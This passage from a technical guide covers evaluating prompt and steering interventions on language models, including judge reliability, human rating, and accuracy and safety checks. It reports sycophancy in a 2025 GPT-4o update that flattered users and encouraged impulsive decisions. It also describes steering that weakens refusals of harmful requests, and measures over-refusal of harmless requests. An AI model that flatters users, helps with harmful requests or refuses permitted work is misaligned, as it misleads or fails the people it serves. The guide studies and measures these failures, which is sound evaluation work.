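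The human check in MetaSteer, from September 2026, is much smaller and instead compares the judge's scores with a person's. Jafari and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and one postgraduate student score 50 outputs, 25 from each of two earlier evaluation set-ups, under identical instructions. The intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently two raters score the same items, was about 0.70, where 1 is perfect consistency. The version they used ignores constant differences in leniency, so a judge that always scored one point higher than the student would still get a 1.

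This correlation is moderate evidence that the judge scores outputs much as one person does, though with only 50 outputs, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8. It does not show that people prefer MetaSteer's answers, because nobody compared steered and unsteered answers blind. Overall agreement can also be high even if the judge is unreliable on one method. In a separate test with three LLM judges, agreement was 0.81 across all steering methods combined but ranged from 0.33 to 0.83 for individual methods.

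### Combining human labels with judge verdicts

A human check of 50 or 200 outputs can show whether the judge is roughly right, and it can also help correct the judge's result. Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to estimate the judge's error, then subtracts that estimate from the judge's result on a much larger set.

Suppose the judge gives the new answers a 60% win rate on 2,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts, which people have also labelled, the judge gives 61% and people give 54%. The judge is therefore seven points too generous on the labelled prompts, and the corrected estimate is

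60% + (54% − 61%) = 53%

The judged gain of ten points falls to three. To calculate its margin of error, we need to know how often the judge and people disagree on individual prompts. In the formula that Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give for the method, *N* is the number of prompts with only a judge's verdict and *n* is the number with both:

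variance = variance of the judge's scores ÷ *N* + variance of (human score − judge's score) ÷ *n*

If they disagree on 10% of the labelled prompts, that is 20 prompts. The judge must have favoured the new answer on 17 of them and the old answer on 3, because the difference of 14 produces the seven-point gap. The variance is then

0.24 ÷ 2,000 + (0.10 − 0.07²) ÷ 200 ≈ 0.0006

This gives a margin of error of about 4.8 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 54% with a margin of 6.9 points, so adding the judge's verdicts makes the estimate more precise. But if the judge and people disagree on 40% of prompts, the margin grows to about 9.0 points, which is wider than the margin from the human labels alone.

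In this example, the method beats the human labels alone only if disagreement is below about 23%. Real disagreement is often higher. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences from Arena 68.34% of the time, so it disagreed on about 32%. Some of that disagreement is noise in single votes, which several raters per prompt would reduce. But two answers from the same model may be harder to tell apart than answers from different models.

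A simple change prevents the judge from making the estimate worse. The developer mixes the corrected estimate with the plain human one:

λ × corrected estimate + (1 − λ) × human estimate

The best λ is higher when the judge's scores are more strongly correlated with people's, and approaches zero when they are unrelated. These are the results for the worked case:

| Disagreement | Margin, full correction | Margin, best λ | Human labels that would give the same precision |
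|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.8 | 4.4 | 486 |
| 32% | 8.1 | 6.5 | 225 |
| 40% | 9.0 | 6.8 | 207 |

At the rate of disagreement seen with GPT-5.2, 2,000 judge verdicts are worth about 25 extra human labels.

There is an easier way to get almost the same answer by hand, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) includes it among the methods it tests on Arena votes. In the 40% case, the judge chose the new answer on 122 of the labelled prompts, and people agreed on 75 of them, or 61.5%. On the other 78, people chose the new answer 33 times, or 42.3%. Applying these rates to the judge's verdicts on the 2,000 prompts gives

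0.60 × 61.5% + 0.40 × 42.3% ≈ 53.8%

All these calculations assume that the labelled prompts are a random sample of the whole set. If people label a larger share of the cases where the judge's verdict seemed uncertain, the sample is no longer typical. The developer can correct for this by weighting each label by one divided by its chance of selection. If people label 40% of the uncertain cases and 10% of the others, each labelled uncertain case counts 2.5 times and each of the other labelled cases counts 10 times.

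Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) extend this to rankings of many models in which earlier votes influence which models people compare next (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*). They prove that, with large samples, their weighting never makes the estimate less precise. They also prove that a platform with an imperfect judge has to keep sending some randomly chosen comparisons to people. A better judge reduces the number needed.

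### How many labels can a judge save?

Dorner and colleagues show that the possible saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. With an unlimited supply of judge verdicts,

effective human labels = *n* ÷ (1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 makes 200 labels worth about 267. Doubling their value takes a correlation of about 0.71.

Their main result is that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half. This holds however many verdicts the judge supplies, provided the human labels and the verdicts are both binary, such as right or wrong. A slightly weaker version covers judges that give graded scores. The limit exists because a weaker judge misjudges many answers the model got right, which lowers the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels.

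The limit also applies to win rates, with the share of wins replacing the model's accuracy. In the table's 10% case, 200 labels are worth 486, which exceeds the limit because that judge matches people on 90% of prompts while the new answers win only 54%. A judge that good would be unusual on such a close comparison. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a judge rarely saved more than half the labels, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

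A high agreement rate is not enough to trust a judge without human labels. A judge that agrees with people on a share *r* of prompts can still be wrong about the win rate by up to 1 − *r* if all its mistakes go the same way. At 90% agreement, the judge's win rate could be 60% when people are evenly split, an error larger than the gains from many cheap interventions.

### What raters miss

Everything so far treats the human label as the truth, but a rater may not notice that an answer is wrong. Wu and Aji tested this by having GPT-4 write 12 versions of the answer to each of 40 general questions. Some versions were half as long, and some contained factual errors, spelling mistakes or bad grammar. In one answer about coping with stress, one of the major errors was advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day. They checked and edited the answers by hand, then collected 5,280 comparisons from 377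 crowd-workers. Twenty people with at least a master's degree judged 200 of the same comparisons.

The table gives chess-style ratings for five of the versions. All are about 100 words long except the short one.

| Version | Crowd-workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
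| Correct, with grammatical mistakes | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

Crowd-workers rated answers with major errors above short correct ones and slightly above ungrammatical correct ones. They preferred the fully correct version to the one with major errors, but the 66-point rating difference means it would win only about 59% of comparisons. With expert raters, it would win about 83%. GPT-4 also rated answers with major errors above ungrammatical correct ones, so a replication with people could have repeated the judge's mistake.

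Crowd-workers and experts barely agreed beyond chance (kappa = 0.08), which matters for anyone who treats their ratings as interchangeable. The expert ratings are imprecise, though, because they come from only 200 comparisons. The preference for longer answers may also be partly reasonable, since a 50-word answer leaves things out.

Wu and Aji then had raters assess accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This made GPT-4's accuracy ratings much better but did not significantly improve the crowd-workers' ratings. Asking about accuracy is therefore not enough if raters don't check the facts. They need time and access to sources, and the developer can test the raters by planting an error in one answer in a few of the pairs.

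### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update changed the model's weights, so it was not a training-free intervention, but it shows that a change can pass a test with real users and still be harmful.

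According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new version of its model generally did well on automatic evaluations. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, in which different users receive different versions, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

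One likely reason the user test missed the problem is that it relied partly on the same kind of signal as the training. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and its A/B tests also track those ratings. A prompt tuned on user ratings would have the same weakness, even if the developer tested it on new users.

People can also like an answer when they read it but end up worse off for following it, and a side-by-side comparison records only their first reaction. For interventions that affect tone or emotional support, the developer should add a direct test for sycophancy, such as checking whether the model changes a correct answer when the user objects. The developer should also consider comments from experienced testers, even when the average score is good. OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over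 such concerns even if A/B tests look positive.

OpenAI first responded with a training-free intervention, changing the system prompt on Sunday night to reduce the harm. On Monday, it began restoring the old model.

### Differences among users

A human win rate averages over people who may want different things. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the overall ranking was 0.43 with chess-style Elo ratings and 0.04 (not significantly different from zero) with the Bradley–Terry model.

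Gârbacea and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that overall rankings fail most users, because the individual rankings are very noisy. Users submitted 59 queries each on average, and the 2023 dataset covers 20 models, so each model appeared only about six times in a typical user's votes. Even people with identical tastes would produce quite different rankings from so few votes. Two methods applied to the same votes also gave very different results, which suggests that much of the disagreement between users' rankings comes from estimation. Still, the study found that users differ widely in what they ask about and how they write, so some real differences in preference are likely.

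A 54% win rate for an intervention could mean that every user prefers the new answers 54% of the time, or that 60% of users prefer them 70% of the time and the other 40% prefer them only 30% of the time. In the second case, it would be better to offer the intervention as a setting than to switch it on for everyone.

The developer needs enough verdicts from each person to distinguish these cases. Suppose every rater judges 20 pairs. If all raters have the same tastes, chance alone will give their individual win rates a standard deviation of about 11 points. With the two groups, it will be about 22 points. A developer who collects one or two verdicts from each of several hundred people can't see the difference.

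### What a human result settles, and when to use experts

If human raters also prefer the new answers, the whole gain can't come from a preference that only models have. If the raters resemble the intended users, the result shows that those users prefer the new answers when they first read them. It doesn't show why, so human comparisons need the same controls for length and formatting as comparisons by a model judge. It also doesn't show that the answers are accurate or safe, or that people would still prefer them after a month of use.

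A human study that fails to replicate the judge's result doesn't necessarily contradict it. If people prefer the new answers 54% of the time, with a margin of error of 6.9 points, the true figure could be anywhere from about 47% to 61%. That range includes both 50%, which would mean no gain, and the judge's 60%. The study counts against the judge only if its interval excludes the judge's figure. As in a judge swap, the difference between the human and judge verdicts on each prompt gives a more direct test.

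Ordinary users are the right raters for tone, clarity and convenience. The developer needs experts when a typical reader could not spot a serious mistake, such as a wrong drug dose, a wrong legal deadline or a security flaw in a program. General qualifications may not be enough. Wu and Aji's experts had strong English and at least a master's degree, but they rated answers with one minor factual error almost as highly as correct ones.

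Expert panels are hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which evaluates models on decisions that business executives face, warns that a different group of evaluators would give different numbers. It also notes that organisations lose access to their experts over time, so adding a newer model may mean repeating the whole study. A developer should therefore have the same experts judge the old and new answers in the same sessions, and save their individual verdicts.

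Prediction-powered inference can in principle reduce the number of expert labels needed, with crowd-workers in place of the LLM judge. Crowd-workers would rate all the pairs, experts would rate a random sample of them, and the difference between the two groups' ratings on that sample would correct the crowd's overall result. But the saving still depends on how well the two sets of ratings correlate. If crowd-workers and experts agree as little as they did in Wu and Aji's study, the crowd's ratings will add almost nothing, and the money is better spent on more expert labels.

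## Are the answers still accurate and safe?

Judges and people can both prefer an answer that contains a serious mistake, so a developer has to measure accuracy and safety directly. This means testing accuracy with questions that have known answers and counting specific safety failures, such as helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. The developer runs each test with and without the intervention.

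### Questions with known answers

Feuer and colleagues built SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks into 152,380 test items with known answers and gives separate scores for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They used it to study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. The study is useful here because they scored the same models with both a judge and the known answers, although preference training changes the weights and so is not a training-free intervention.

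The table shows three models before and after preference training. The models were trained on different conversations in the earlier stage. The judged score is the win rate on Arena-Hard.

| Earlier training data | Judged score | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| Tulu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
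| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

All three models scored higher with the judge but lost world knowledge. Each knowledge score has a margin of error of 0.5 points, so the losses of 1.0 to 1.8 points are probably real. The changes in instruction following are well within their margins of about 3.5 points. The Magpie model became clearly safer, while the other two were about as safe as before. Readers could not have inferred this mix of gains and losses from the judged scores.

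The losses may be specific to this kind of training. Feuer and colleagues used only one set of preference data. Some other training methods did better than the one in the table, although none improved on the starting model in every respect.

In a comparison of eight leading models of the time, Arena-Hard's scores had a correlation of only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. LiveBench and HELM had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. These figures are imprecise because they come from only eight models, but the gap is large.

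Judges can do much better when asked about correctness. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ranked 10 to 27 models on each of five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions). They removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so the models had to write out their answers. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, saw two answers without the answer key and picked the one it considered more likely to be correct. On four of the benchmarks, the resulting ranking put only 6–9% of model pairs in the wrong order, based on their true accuracy. On SimpleQA it put 20% in the wrong order, compared with 38% when the same judge marked each answer right or wrong.

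In almost 60% of these comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, and superficial features then strongly affected the judge's preference. Remeli and Hardt found that this preference varied between 81% and 29% depending on whether an answer kept repeating text after giving its final result. The effect disappeared when only one answer was right. The more accurate model also tended to win when both answers were right, so in this study the superficial features partly reflected ability.

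Judging is harder in a test of a cheap intervention than in Remeli and Hardt's study. The developer usually asks the judge which answer is better overall, and the two versions of the model may differ very little in accuracy. Remeli and Hardt left out models whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. There is also no reason to expect a prompt that improves the style of a model's answers to improve their accuracy.

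Suppose a new prompt makes answers warmer but slightly less accurate. On 460 of 500 questions, both versions are right or both are wrong. On the rest, only the old version is right on 25 and only the new one on 15. When one answer is right and the other wrong, the judge picks the right one 90% of the time. Otherwise it picks the warmer one 60% of the time. The new prompt's win rate is

(0.6 × 460 + 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 25) ÷ 500 ≈ 58%

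The judge's score rose by eight points even though accuracy fell by two percentage points and the judge is good at spotting errors. The few answers that changed in accuracy had less effect on the score than the many that changed only in tone.

An accuracy test should use questions on the subjects that users ask about, and a program should mark the answers where possible, for example by running unit tests on code or comparing a final number. Both versions of the model need the same instructions for formatting the final answer, or the test may measure formatting. The developer should also put some questions in a later turn of a conversation, since an intervention can improve the first answer and worsen the second, as URIAL did on one model.

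### False claims in open-ended answers

Most users' questions have no answer key, but many of the answers contain claims that someone can look up. In July 2026, Arena added an optional leaderboard setting that combines visitors' votes with a check of these claims. A program splits each answer into single claims and drops opinions, fiction and anything else that can't be checked on the web. Search agents then estimate the probability that each remaining claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins on factuality, and a wider gap counts as a stronger win.

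Arena has checked over two million claims this way. In ordinary chats, about 87% were true. Across models, visitors' preferences were only weakly positively correlated with factuality. When Arena gave factuality more weight, OpenAI's models and SpaceXAI's Grok models mostly rose or held steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models mostly fell or held steady. The default weight for factuality is 25%.

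This approach differs from style control, which discounts length and formatting in case they hide errors. Arena argues that good presentation is worth rewarding, and that it is better to look for errors directly.

A factuality score isn't enough by itself, because a model that refuses every question makes no false claims. Under Arena's rules, when only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties if the claims are true and loses if they are false. A model that says nothing therefore never loses on factuality, and only the visitors' votes count against it.

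A developer can run the same kind of check on answers with and without an intervention, but should report the number of false claims per answer as well as the share of claims that are true. Suppose a prompt raises the number of claims per answer from five to ten, and 87% are true in both cases. The number of false claims per answer then rises from 0.65 to 1.3. Whether that is acceptable depends on how useful the extra true claims are to the reader.

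The fact-checker is an AI system, so a person should verify a sample of its decisions, including some claims it accepted. It can't catch bad reasoning or bad advice that contains no false statement.

### What else does steering change?

A steering vector changes activations that the model also uses for other purposes, so it can affect more than its target. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, introduced SteerScope, a set of 15 measures, to find out how much. They tested 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The methods belong to four families:

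- vectors calculated from activations, such as the difference between two averages
- vectors and other changes to activations learned by training on examples
- changes that a separate network generates from a description of the target
- two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, for comparison

The targets were 500 concepts from a public list of features found inside Gemma models. For each concept, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 72 pairs of answers, one expressing the concept and one not, from which the methods could learn. (Full fine-tuning covered only 20 concepts, to save computing time.)

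One measure records the intended effect. GPT-4o-mini scored answers to AlpacaEval's instructions 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept. Eleven measures record side effects:

- fluency
- relevance to the instruction
- exact instruction following
- language understanding
- knowledge
- mathematics
- harmful compliance
- over-refusal
- truthfulness
- two kinds of social bias

The last three measures are how well the effect carries over to other languages, how many training examples it needs, and how much it depends on which examples are used.

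For each side effect, Yang and colleagues subtracted the score with steering from the score without it, so a positive number means harm. They rescaled the eleven differences and averaged them, then repeated this at several steering strengths, because a weak setting can look safe only because it does very little.

No activation-steering method produced a stronger effect than prompting on either model without also causing more side effects. For the prompting method, an LLM wrote a short instruction for each concept. Stronger intended effects generally came with stronger side effects. Methods that learned from examples did better than vectors calculated directly from activations.

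A-PSR is a method that learns how strongly to steer each token. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average side effect of 0.12. It beats prompting on the overall score of AxBench, an older benchmark that combines the concept score with only relevance and fluency. That result is not enough to show that A-PSR is better than prompting when knowledge, mathematics, bias and safety count too.

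The next table gives results for four of the methods on the smaller model. Scores range from 0 to 2, and each figure is the change from the same model without steering. The other languages are Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other languages | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
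| Prompt written by an LLM | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer (generated by a network) | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Prompting also made answers somewhat less relevant. In other languages, most methods kept their effect on the concept, but 11 of 13 reduced the relevance of answers more than they did in English. A developer who tests steering only in English could therefore miss this larger loss.

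Some weak steering settings improved scores they weren't meant to affect. Steering in the opposite direction removed or reversed these improvements, which suggests that the concepts overlap inside the model.

SteerScope does not show that prompting is always better. Steering reached stronger effects than prompting, and its strength is easier to adjust. Both models are small and date from 2024, and the scores for the concept, relevance and fluency came from GPT-4o-mini. The average also weights all eleven side effects equally, so an average of 0.09 could mean a slight loss on every measure or the complete collapse of one. The developer therefore needs to look at each result separately.

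Steering can also have unexpected effects on safety. *SteeringSafety* (2025) tested five steering methods on three model families, using 18 datasets that cover nine areas of safety. Social behaviours worsened most, by up to 76%. Steering for hallucination changed the political views that models expressed, and the changes differed between models. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that steering for traits unrelated to safety can also weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

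### Can anyone predict the side effects?

Testing every behaviour after each change takes a lot of work, so it would help to know which ones to check. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (August 2026) mapped how steering one behaviour affected the others. Their list of 67 behaviours ranged from concision and empathy to detecting harmful intent. They found working steering vectors for 52 of them in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B.

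For each vector, the model answered 96 prompts at five strengths, four times each. The prompts included vague requests, coding problems, upset customers and borderline safety questions, so that each behaviour had a chance to appear. Gemma-4-31B scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly from 1 to 4. Ong and colleagues then fitted a line to each behaviour's scores against steering strength. If scores for giving examples rise as steering for initiative gets stronger, that is a side effect.

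They found a statistically significant effect in 33–50% of the pairs they tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each behaviour steered. The typical significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points over the usable range of steering strengths, and the largest exceeded one point. Random vectors changed scores by only about 0.007. The number of side effects varied widely by behaviour: on the smallest model, steering for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering for detecting harmful intent changed 9.

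A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in these effects. It ranged from short answers to answers with more initiative, deeper explanation and step-by-step help. A steering vector meant for something else can therefore easily make answers more elaborate, which some judges reward. Length alone accounted for no more than 19% of the effects, so controlling for it would remove only part of this pattern.

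Steering for one behavior often affected a second behavior differently than steering for the second affected the first. On the smallest model, steering for thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering for disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs. Checking whether two steering vectors point in similar directions, a common shortcut, can't predict these opposite effects because the similarity is the same whichever vector comes first. Even the best version of this check explained at most 23% of the variation.

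Ong and colleagues instead predicted the effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* from ordinary answers, written without steering:

predicted effect = (*W* × *v*ᵢ) · *r*ⱼ

Here *v*ᵢ is the steering vector. *W* estimates what a change at the steered layer will look like a few layers later, and *r*ⱼ is the direction in that later layer that indicates behaviour *j*. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If *W* × *v*ᵢ is (0.5, −0.2) and *r*ⱼ is (1, 2), the prediction is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, a slight increase.

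This method got the direction right 68–78% of the time among the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was worse at predicting size. A simple record of which behaviours usually change most was better at finding the largest effects, but it requires steering data from earlier tests. Ong and colleagues tested the predictions only on the 37 to 46 behaviours, out of 67, that they could recognise reliably from activations.

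A forecast that is wrong about a quarter of the time can help a developer decide what to test first, but it can't replace the test. The measurements behind it also come from an LLM judge. A second judge from another developer agreed closely with the first (a correlation of 0.93). But one of the researchers also rated answers for 15 of the main behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and these ratings reached the researchers' target correlation of 0.70 with the judge's on only four behaviours. Each comparison used just 20 answers, so some of the poor agreement may be due to chance, but the exact count of side effects is still uncertain.

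### Four safety checks

Any intervention that will reach users needs tests of harmful compliance, over-refusal, sycophancy and honesty. A model can pass any one of these tests and still be bad in another way, so each test needs to be paired with another.

Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests for which the model gives real help. The requests should cover several kinds of harm, because a model may refuse to help with violence but still help with fraud. Over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests, should be tested alongside it, using both requests that look suspicious, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, and ordinary requests from the intended users. A change will show up sooner in the suspicious-looking requests, but the ordinary ones are needed to estimate how often users will be wrongly refused.

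To test for sycophancy, the developer can ask questions with known answers, have the user object to each correct answer without giving a reason, and count how often the model abandons it. Suppose the model abandons 12 of 150 correct answers without a friendly new prompt and 30 of 150 with it. The rate has risen from 8% to 20%, even if the model's first answers are as accurate as before. The developer also needs to have the user give valid corrections to wrong answers and check that the model accepts them, because a prompt that made the model reject every objection would get a perfect score on the first test.

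Honesty is harder to measure. Feuer and colleagues use world knowledge as a stand-in, reasoning that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it. But a model that knows less can be more honest if it admits what it doesn't know. Suppose a prompt that encourages caution has these results on 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 60 | 30 | 10 |
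| With the prompt | 55 | 10 | 35 |

The model now gets five fewer questions right but makes 20 fewer false statements. When it answers, it is right 85% of the time instead of 67%. A single accuracy score would show only the loss of five, so the developer should report all three columns. The five lost answers still matter, because a model that always says "I don't know" makes no false statements.

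### How to count refusals

The test results for AlignBeam, which mixes a safe model's next-word probabilities into the first few tokens of an answer, depend heavily on the method of counting. Chawla and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if it contained any of 22 phrases, such as "I cannot", "sorry" or "illegal". By this count, the average refusal rate over five models on AdvBench rose from 38.1% to 91.5%. They also used a separate classifier to check whether each answer was harmful. The last two rows of the table both show Llama-3.1-8B, each with a different safe model.

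| Model being protected | Safe model | Refusals by phrase | Answers judged not harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five | Qwen2.5-3B | 38.1% → 91.5% | 66.5% → 97.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B | 17.5% → 94.4% | 52.5% → 98.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 17.5% → 7.1% | 52.5% → 99.6% |

With the Llama safe model, phrase matching suggests that AlignBeam made the model less safe, but the classifier found almost no harmful answers. Phrase matching misses refusals from the tuned Llama model, which declines politely in words that aren't on the list. It can also count an answer as a refusal when it apologises and then helps.

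AlignBeam's average gain was 53.4 points when measured by phrase matching and 30.7 when measured by the classifier. Chawla and colleagues argue that phrase matching understates AlignBeam's benefit, but that is true of the final refusal rate, not the average gain. The gains differ mostly because the unprotected models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, which the classifier correctly labeled harmless but the phrase list didn't count as a refusal. Treating such text as either a proper refusal or a dangerous answer is misleading. Sorting answers into harmful help, refusals and nonsense avoids this problem, and a person should check a sample from each group.

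Success on one set of harmful requests may not carry over to another. On WildJailbreak, a harder set, the average refusal rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%.

Harmless requests also need testing, because the safe model's caution carries over to them. AlignBeam's large rise in refusals on XSTest is hard to interpret, because XSTest mixes harmless requests with ones a model should refuse. The rate appears to cover all 450 requests, so part of the rise may be proper refusals. OR-Bench-Hard and JBB-Benign contain only harmless requests, so their results are easier to interpret. The table shows refusals by phrase for Llama-3.1-8B.

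| Method | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | JBB-Benign (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 15.0% | 11.0% | 10.0% |
| Fixed refusal opening | 97.7% | 82.0% | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| LlamaGuard filter on requests | 99.4% | 98.2% | 34.5% | 38.0% |
| AlignBeam | 94.4% | 79.6% | 22.3% | 26.0% |

AlignBeam roughly doubled over-refusal on these two sets. It still refused fewer harmless requests than LlamaGuard, a model that screens requests, but it also refused fewer harmful ones, so LlamaGuard would look best if only harmful requests were tested. The fixed opening, which starts the answer with words of refusal and lets the model continue, is much simpler and did almost as well. AlignBeam's advantage on JBB-Benign was three requests out of 100, and it would look more impressive than it is without this baseline.

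The acceptable amount of over-refusal depends on who uses the system. Suppose that out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 5,000 are harmless but look suspicious. At the rates for AdvBench and OR-Bench-Hard, AlignBeam would stop about 77 more harmful requests and refuse about 565 more harmless ones. That might be acceptable in a chatbot for the general public, but probably not in a tool for pharmacists, who ask about dangerous doses as part of their job.

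Chawla and colleagues also checked accuracy, which fell by 0.4 points on both GSM8K (77.0% to 76.6%) and MedQA, a medical test (13.1% to 12.7%). A model that scores 13% has little accuracy left to lose, so the MedQA result is weak evidence of whether the intervention harmed accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy with one candidate answer and no judge, but safety with three candidates and a judge choosing among them, so the two results describe different versions of the system. A developer should run every test on the version that users will get.

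### How large a loss is acceptable?

"No significant loss" is a weak finding, because a small test will usually miss a real loss. The developer should set the largest acceptable loss before the test and accept the intervention only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below that limit. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

Both versions should answer the same items, and the calculation then depends on the items where their results differ. Let *b* be the number that only the old version gets right, *c* the number that only the new version gets right, and *n* the total:

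change in accuracy = (*c* − *b*) ÷ *n*

standard error = √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n*

Suppose that on 1,000 questions, *b* is 40 and *c* is 34. Accuracy has fallen by 0.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.7 points, so the true change could be between a loss of 2.3 points and a gain of 1.1. The intervention passes if the developer had set a limit of three points, but not if the limit was two, in which case the developer needs more questions.

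The exact McNemar test, which *mimeo* (2026) uses for paired comparisons, also counts only the items where the two versions differ. It gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 40 to 34, which is high (*p* ≈ 0.56). The test therefore found no clear change, but that doesn't show that the loss is below two points.

If the versions differ on about 7.4% of questions, as in this example, and there is no real loss, the developer needs about 1,450 questions for an 80% chance of passing a two-point limit. A one-point limit requires about 5,800. The developer should base the limit on what users can tolerate, not on the number of questions available.

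The more tests an intervention faces, the less likely it is to pass them all. Suppose a harmless intervention has an 80% chance of meeting each of eleven limits, the number of side effects in SteerScope. If the results are independent, it will meet all eleven only about 9% of the time. Raising the chance for each test to 98% brings the chance of meeting all eleven back to 80%, but takes about twice as many items per test. It is usually better to choose a few measures that matter to the users, test them thoroughly, and treat the rest as warnings to follow up.

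Rare failures need a different calculation. If the model helps with none of 300 harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials with no failures. A 1% failure rate means 100 harmful answers a day for a service that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day.

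The failure rate may have changed even if the model never fails in testing, with the intervention off or on. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the second set of 300 trials would still show no failures 22% of the time. Requests on which the original model already fails fairly often are better for detecting a change. Each of the 300 trials also needs a different request. The limit applies only to requests like those in the test, which may be easier to recognise as harmful than real users' requests.

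## What does a full check of one intervention look like?

Suppose a developer has two system prompts for the same chatbot, each meant to make its answers more helpful. Both prompts and their results are invented. The developer set the pass marks before the final run, whose questions had not been used to write either prompt. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| Check | Pass mark | Prompt A | Prompt B |
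|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate, 500 prompts | None | 63% (59–67) | 58% (54–62) |
| Length of answers | None | 40% longer | About the same |
| Win rate after length and style control | Interval above 50% | 54% (49–59) | 57% (52–62) |
| Win rate with a second judge | Interval above 50% | 56% (52–60) | 56% (52–60) |
| Win rate among people | Interval above 50% | 52% of 200 pairs (45–59) | 57% of 600 pairs (53–61) |
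| Accuracy, 1,000 questions | Loss below 2 points | 71.2% → 70.8% | 71.2% → 71.2% |
| Harmful compliance, 300 requests | Rise below 1.5 points | 2 → 9 | 2 → 2 |

To keep the table short, it includes only one of the four safety tests. Over-refusal, sycophancy and honesty would each need a row.

### Prompt A

Prompt A has the higher raw win rate, but its answers are 40% longer, and length and style account for nine of its 13 points in the regression. The remaining four could be chance, since the interval includes 50%. They could also understate the real gain if the extra text contains facts or steps readers need.

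The second judge's 56% meets the pass mark but doesn't show that the model improved. That judge read the same long answers and may have rewarded them for the same reason as the first judge, so the developer should apply the regression to its verdicts too. Its figure is also seven points below the first judge's on the same prompts. Noise wouldn't usually produce a gap that large, so part of the raw gain probably came from preferences specific to the first judge.

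The human raters also read the answers at full length. If they had valued the extra text much, they would have favoured the new answers, but they chose them only 52% of the time. The interval around that figure excludes the first judge's 63% but not a gain of a few points. Reliably detecting a true win rate of 54% would take about 1,200 pairs.

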